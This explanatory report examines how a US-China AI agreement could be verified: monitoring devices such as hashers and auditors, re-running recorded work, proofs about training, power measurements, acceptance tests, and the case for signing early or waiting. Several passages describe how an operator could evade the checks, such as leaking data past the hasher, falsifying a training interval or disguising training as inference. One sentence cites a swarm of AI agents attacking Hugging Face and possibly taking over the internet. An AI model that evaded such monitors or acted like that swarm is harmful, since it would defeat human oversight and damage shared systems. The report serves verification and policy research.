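Cankaya, who works at MIRI, proposes that each government rely only on its own electronics. His design, a working draft published to attract criticism, places two kinds of equipment in the host's data centre. A hasher records fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. An auditor, a small set of isolated computers, later re-runs a random sample of the work.

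Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a letter:

1. The request enters through the monitored connection and the translation leaves the same way. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass, gives the hasher a copy of the signal.
2. The hasher computes hashes of groups of data packets, without working out which packets belong to the letter. It sends the hashes out on a fibre that also has a splitter, so both governments receive them.
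3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the hasher is sending nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which states that these hashes belong to a translation.
4. Some time later, the inspecting government happens to pick those hashes and sends its choice to the auditor through a one-way link.
5. The operator gives the auditor the original traffic, the model and the technical details of the job. If the traffic does not match the recorded hashes, or the operator cannot produce it, the operator has failed the check.
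6. The auditor runs the model on the same request and compares the result with the recorded translation.
7. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the agreement allowed this use.
8. At least three computers do this work separately, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the site, and both governments see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

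The customer receives the translation as usual, but the inspecting government receives only hashes and a verdict. The model and the copies of the letter and translation used in the audit stay inside the data centre.

Re-running the job is hard because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a model's answer. To reproduce an answer exactly, the operator has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. Another method, DiFR, allows small differences and tests whether the recorded answer is statistically plausible.

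#### How much a sample can show

The sampling formula used earlier for counting chips also works for auditing recorded work. If *n* random audits find no violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the recorded work broke the rules. Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random audits found no violation, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, even though they had checked only one in 1.6 million.

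That is a strong result against large-scale cheating. But if all requests used the same amount of compute, 0.028% of the fleet would still be 56 chips. This is far too few for a frontier training run, but eight H100s were enough for about half of the research advances Barnett studied. The 0.028% figure also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it sees.

An operator could also try to get data past the hasher, for instance by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, about a gigabyte could leak in three months, which is too little for the weights of a large model but plenty for research results.

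The host worries more about the computers in the auditor, because some of them belong to its rival and handle the host's model weights. Cankaya's fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the operator prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran a computation correctly. The rival's computers would then never handle the weights. These proofs are slow. He cites a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce proofs for the 11,000 daily audits in the example, but for a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long.

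#### What exists so far

Ordinary network taps are an established product. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network. The engineering firm amodo reports that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Some parts of Cankaya's design don't exist yet, including a filter built into fixed circuits to remove hidden signals from network traffic. Nobody has published a test of the whole system.

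### Proofs about training

To prove how it trained a model, a developer could save the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. An auditor would pick one interval, start from the earlier weights and repeat the training to see whether the result matches the later weights.

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 10,000 intervals of 10²¹ FLOP each. An auditor with 1,000 H100s could repeat one interval in about 42 minutes. Repeating ten would take about seven hours and 0.1% of the original compute. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the record, an auditor who checked ten intervals at random would have about a 65% chance of detecting it.

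But a cheat might need to falsify only one interval. It could train a model secretly elsewhere, insert the weights into the official record and continue training from there. Ten random checks would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the false interval. Auditors would do better to look for intervals with unusually large weight changes, though the cheat could spread the change over many intervals. Baker and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

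Training is also harder to record than inference because the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The hasher would have to surround the entire cluster or monitor much faster internal connections. The AViD report still describes proof of training as future research. Researchers at the workshop discussed zero-knowledge proofs of the amount of compute used in training, which would be especially useful for a cap. A reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests starting with inference and testing finished models until proofs about training are ready.

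### Physical measurements

Training usually draws more power than inference, and its power use swings widely because thousands of chips work in step. Inference tends to draw power more evenly. An inspector can measure the difference from outside the machines while learning almost nothing about the model, which is why the AViD report considers such coarse measurements useful between rivals.

Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to tell training from inference and estimate the size of the model being trained or run. Some of these readings normally come from the host's own machines, which could report false ones. The AViD report mentions early work on the power signatures of individual chips. IFP considers it an open question whether any of this would still work if the operator disguised its training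 as inference. Such disguise may be possible but costly.

Physical measurements may be more useful for finding work that is missing from the operator's register. Inspectors would estimate how much power the declared jobs should have used and compare that estimate with the meter reading. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s were wrong by 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. At the rate used earlier, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how much power a given job should use.

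### How long might this take?

Published estimates of the time needed are few and rough. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates a few years of serious effort. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), attributes an estimate of one to two years to Plan A, but this is unconfirmed. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and its announcement gives no timetable for verification. Cankaya's goal, which is not a forecast, is to design a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months.

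The delays have different causes:

| Method | Research | Manufacture | Installation | Mutual trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Resisting physical attack | New chips, which take years | Replacing insecure chips | Each side suspects chips the other designed or controls |
| Hasher and auditor | Exact re-runs of frontier models; blocking hidden signals | Mostly available parts, but not yet in quantity | Fitting and guarding every connection | The rival's computers handle model weights |
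| Proofs about training | Detecting falsified records | Large audit clusters | Monitoring very fast connections | The auditor needs training data and code |
| Physical measurements | Detecting disguised work | Tamper-proof enclosures | Meters and sensors in each hall | Agreeing on which readings are suspicious |

Governments can shorten the research and manufacturing delays by spending more, but distrust is harder to reduce with money. CargoScan used X-rays, a familiar technology, yet it entered service almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived at Votkinsk. If Plan A's figure is right and covers only development, approval by both governments could add considerable time. A three-month agreement signed in December 2026 would expire before any of the harder methods were ready.

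### Current preparation

IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on technical AI verification worldwide. The nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised the AViD workshop in May 2026. Participants gave particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, because it seems feasible with present methods and companies could use it to show that nobody has tampered with their products. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype. Companies could fund part of the work for commercial reasons, though a hostile state may not accept a product that satisfies their customers.

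The Future of Life Institute initiated another workshop, which brought about 40 people to Berkeley for two days. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, participants mostly agreed on a first product much like Cankaya's design, in which the operator declares its work and the inspecting side checks it with a secure group of computers and with devices that can be added to existing data centres. They also compared two ways of building the network taps: programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and custom circuits, which are more secure.

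IFP wants the US government to organise this work. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and donors, led jointly by companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The consortium would fund research, run prize competitions, lend out hardware and build a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify the work. One rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, which is an obstacle for small teams. IFP also wants two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to fund prototypes and basic science.

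Under IFP's modest proposal for the US-China dialogue, the two governments would discuss which verification technologies they might use and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. Each would then develop the technology at home. This would protect secrets and could begin immediately, but each country might build devices that the other refuses to let in. Joint work on verification would also go beyond the dialogue's published terms.

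### Why each side must check the other's equipment

A country that supplies a monitoring device to another could hide a transmitter in it to steal the host's secrets. A host that supplies its own device could program it to overlook forbidden work. The host could also tamper with a working device after installation.

Taking a device apart helps only if it is simple. Specialists can examine a glass splitter under a microscope, and Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap so that either side can take one to a laboratory at any time. A modern processor is too complex to examine reliably, so Cankaya's design has each side repeat the other's calculations and compare the results. A state could still practise attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment, so a device that passes one inspection needs testing throughout its life.

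### From prototype to accepted method

A method could enter service in five steps, and the parties could start the first two before signing anything.

To develop a method jointly, American and Chinese specialists would agree on one claim to check, such as "these chips are running only approved models", and write a shared design. They could use public models and older chips so that neither side reveals anything valuable. Even this might need an exemption from American export rules.

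Developers of verification methods have reason to play down their own failures, so other people, including experts from each side, should test the methods by attacking them. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team attacks these methods. According to amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes negative results. IFP proposes a larger contest in which teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

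The parties install and test the system at a neutral site in a third country, on a cluster that holds no secrets. IFP's contest would use clusters of less than one megawatt, enough power for about 700 H100s. A real site may have more than 100 times as many chips, so the parties should next try the system in one hall of a working data centre in each country.

In **parallel running**, human inspectors continue their visits and seal checks while the new system operates. If the system reports that a hall is idle and an inspector finds it warm, both sides learn about the fault before anyone depends on the system. Comparing methods on the same event also shows how far their results differ, as American and Soviet specialists found in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

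**Agreed acceptance tests.** The parties should fix the pass marks before the trials, because afterwards each will know which marks suit it. The following values are examples:

| Question | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system catch cheating? | Each side secretly plants violations | It catches all 59 of 59 |
| Does it accuse honest operators? | It audits work that both sides know is permitted | No false alarms in 3 million audits |
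| Does it leak secrets? | Experts try to get a planted file out through it | They get out less than the agreed limit |
| Does it survive faults? | Testers cut power and network links | It reports every gap in its record |

Catching all 59 planted violations would give 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of violations like them. The test would not show whether the system could catch a trick that neither side had thought of.

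The test for false alarms takes longest. At 10,000 audits a day, a system that wrongly accuses someone in one audit out of 10,000 would produce a false accusation every day on average. At a rate of one in a million, it would produce one about every three months. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the parties would need about 3 million audits without a false alarm, which would take 300 days at 10,000 a day. They could run more audits a day at the neutral site, or accept a higher rate and repeat each failed audit before accusing anyone. A random hardware fault would probably not recur on the second run, while a false record would fail again.

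A system that passes should replace human checks only for the claim it was tested on. If it can show that chips are running approved models, the parties could switch more chips back on for inference, but inspectors would still have to look for hidden sites. The parties would need to repeat the tests whenever an operator introduced a new type of chip or changed its software substantially. Inspectors should keep the right to return to manual checks, in case the system fails or the host withdraws its approval.

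## Is it better to sign early with weak checks or to wait?

Signing early looks better if the agreement is a short halt at the largest declared data centres and either side can leave quickly. Inspectors can already check that kind of halt fairly well. Waiting looks better if the agreement is long or lets training continue under a cap. Better inspections would settle only part of the disagreement, because people who would sign early mostly fear losing control of AI, while those who would wait mostly fear losing to China.

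### The case for signing early

*The Scramble* argues that a president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence will have weeks to act, and that officials will rely on tools they already know. A government that insists on better tools first may therefore fail to get a deal in the weeks when its rival is most willing to sign one.

The essay also expects a deal to speed up work on verification. Its author would not be surprised if the number of specialists grew from fewer than 100 to as many as 10,000 or 100,000. These figures are guesses. More specialists would also not remove delays caused by distrust.

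Delay may also be dangerous in itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. If his forecast is right, verification hardware that needs a few years of work will come too late. But the forecast is one executive's judgement, and he also stresses how hard it would be to verify that authoritarian governments are complying.

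### The case for waiting

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises American negotiators to talk but sign nothing, because a treaty can hurt the side that keeps it. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Members planned their fleets around those limits, so when Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had navies designed for rules their rival no longer accepted. But Japan had to give two years' notice, so its rivals knew the limits would end in 1936. The example therefore supports a clear exit rule more than refusing to sign. R Street's other example, secret Soviet work on biological weapons, is a stronger argument against signing.

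In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire would delay a deal to get a better one. He led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. He puts China eight months behind the United States and argues that it will not keep to limits while it thinks it can catch up. He thinks tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then want a treaty to restrain the Americans, and would comply for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

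The main weakness of this plan is that a crisis could come before the gap widens. McGuire also calls any agreement now "impossible to verify", without distinguishing a cap on training from a data hall that is switched off. If the United States were two years ahead, it might also see little reason to accept limits itself.

A model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute also casts doubt on the plan. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the leader in this model can pause while the follower sprints to catch up. This ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The model reduces the race to four quantities, so it does not refute McGuire's reasoning.

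Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose signing later too. They argue that American law would hold the United States to its promises, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed the rules. They also note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. This is a serious warning for any AI deal, because detecting violations achieves nothing unless someone responds.

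The article's case against verification is weaker. It claims that inspectors cannot check computing time or model weights, in a section its authors say the AI model Claude largely wrote. But the same section calls for the United States to deny China access to chips, cloud computing and even chips already in circulation. To enforce that, the government would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what an inspector needs to know.

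Others think it is too soon to sign. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says that nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that will last. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would prepare now and define the dangerous thresholds first, but are not certain the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm.

### A ban with no inspectors

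The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is an example of an agreement that governments signed without any checks. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), it relies on states' own commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal process for inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

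The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that officially made medicines and vaccines. As Pacific Forum points out, legitimate medical research can hide weapons work.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 20 years after the treaty opened for signature.

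The United States probably also made a false accusation. In 1981 it charged the Soviet Union and its allies with using toxins in Southeast Asia, where witnesses had described a "yellow rain". Scientists who examined the yellow spots found they were full of pollen, and most concluded they were bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge. Nobody could settle either case quickly because there was no right to inspect.

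The treaty still achieved something. Almost every country has joined it, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Countries that want them have to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit staff, run tests or threaten an enemy. States have hardly ever used such weapons since, but Lewis attributes this largely to the weapons being unpredictable, as they may infect the attacker.

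The Soviet programme was one of the largest in history, but it brought no decisive advantage. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and could use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Countries that kept the treaty could therefore survive being deceived. Cheating on an AI agreement would be more dangerous if a hidden project could produce a decisive lead.

The convention is also a warning against signing first and expecting checks to follow. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, was still looking for a chance to strengthen the treaty.

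But the failure did not discredit every later agreement. In January 1993, the year after Yeltsin's admission, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows intrusive inspections. However, they had negotiated most of it before he spoke.

### Who decides what an alarm means?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating at a particular site. Inspectors have a test that catches 90% of cheats but also wrongly flags 10% of honest sites. If the test raises an alarm, then:

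chance of cheating = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

A government that left the agreement after one alarm would be wrong half the time. If a second, independent test also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise to 90%. An early deal therefore needs a rule against acting on a single alarm, though a second test uses up some of the safety margin. As an example of acting too soon, Lewis cites the United States' mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production.

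Better verification tools would not remove the need for judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan A, governments would count chips and make research public, but someone would still have to decide whether missing chip-hours were a clerical error or a hidden project. Critics point out that in the plan's own account of how it might fail, the monitoring works but people explain away the warnings. For example, regulators defer to companies, or leaders underestimate a risk because they want to succeed.

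One proposed remedy is a public standard of conduct for everyone who judges the evidence, including presidents. Officials could appeal to it, but a president under pressure could ignore it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Each government could destroy the other's computing capacity, but in the scenario's example of a disagreement, the two presidents just bargain and threaten each other. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air. Dangerous AI gives no such signal, so a decision to retaliate would depend on experts who often disagree.

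One of the plan's creators replies in the comments that open research and mutual deterrence would still be a significant improvement, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. The critic answers that leaders may not sign a deal that exposes their economies to a rival unless they know how the deal would handle disputes.

A better reply is that without a deal, the same officials would have to interpret intelligence under the same pressure and with less evidence, as they did before bombing the plant in Sudan. The objection is therefore stronger against rules that need expert interpretation than against a simple order to switch off.

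### Ways to limit the risk of signing

#### Expiry and exit

A deal that ends on a fixed date gives a hidden project little time. At the rate used earlier, a secret site with 10,000 chips could complete only about 31% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. But both sides will prepare to resume work when the deal ends, as Soviet scientists did during the testing moratorium that began in 1958. The parties could reduce the advantage of being ready first by restarting in stages, such as by switching on a tenth of the halted chips each week.

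The agreement also needs rules for leaving early. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both require three months' notice, which is as long as the entire interim AI deal. Two weeks would be more practical, and inspectors and seals would stay in place until the notice period ended.

A country might also stop inspections without formally leaving the agreement. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that compliance became harder to confirm. An AI agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal.

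#### Matching steps

The parties could also start with small, reversible steps. Each might switch off 5% of its declared chips, let inspectors confirm this, and go further a week later. If one side cheated on the first step, the other would have lost the use of 5% of its chips for a week.

The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a matching step. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would not accept terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserve a decisive American lead as containment. If one country had ten million chips and the other one million, halving both totals would preserve the ten-to-one ratio, but capping each country at 500,000 would make them equal. Inspectors could check compliance with either rule but could not settle which was fair.

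#### Restraint by the leader

The leader could slow down alone. If the follower keeps advancing at the leader's old speed, then:

remaining lead = original lead − (1 − s) × time

Here *s* is the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old speed. If the leader is eight months ahead, three months at half speed (*s* = 0.5) would shorten its lead by 1.5 months, and a three-month halt (*s* = 0) would shorten it by three. At half speed, the lead would disappear after 16 months.

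josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a one-sided slowdown does not work, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. They are probably right about a slowdown lasting years, but the calculation suggests that the leader could afford one lasting a few months. The real cost might be lower, because a follower that copies the leader would also slow down. It might be higher if AI-driven research made each month count for more.

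A single company has less room for restraint because it also has domestic rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken, but these do not bind its competitors.

#### A narrower deal

Governments could begin with whatever is easiest to agree on. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible deal with China. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be even harder. But a ban on dangerous uses might be difficult to check, and without inspections it would have the same main weakness as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

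*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments only exchange technical practices. The Center for American Progress did not expect the autumn talks to produce a treaty either, but it wanted both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Such talks require little of either government and could prepare for a later deal, but they do not slow AI development by themselves.

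### When each position wins

A government considering a three-month halt has to compare two dangers. Leaving aside the cost of lost services and false alarms, signing is better if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe > added chance of losing the race × harm of losing it

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance the rival will cheat, a 70% chance that inspectors will miss it, and a 20% chance that the hidden project will then gain a decisive lead within three months. Together, these add about 4 percentage points to the chance of losing the race. A government that thinks losing is half as bad as a catastrophe should sign if the halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, the reduction would have to be more than about four points.

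| Condition | Favours signing early | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | The leader can lose a few months and stay ahead | The rivals are almost level, and a small secret gain could decide the race |
| Speed of detection | Governments can find and stop a breach before it pays off | A hidden project could finish first |
| Harm from delay | The danger may arrive before better checks do | The danger is years away and better checks are close |
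| Cost of exit | Either side can leave and resume work quickly | Leaving takes months or exposes a country to attack |

A lead matters only as much as the advantage it brings. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If a slightly better model would not, the 20% in the example is too high and signing becomes more attractive. But leaders act on what they believe, and The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In the two-country model, this belief shrinks the range of rational agreements more than any other.

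Making it easy to leave the agreement also reduces the safety margin. If a government could restart its chips within days of leaving lawfully, it could also seize and restart them within days. Removing the high-speed links between groups of chips would slow a sudden breakout, but it would equally delay an honest country that needed to resume work because its rival had cheated at a hidden site. For a first deal, negotiators should probably accept that delay at the very largest sites, where a seizure would be most dangerous, and rely on seals and switched-off power elsewhere.
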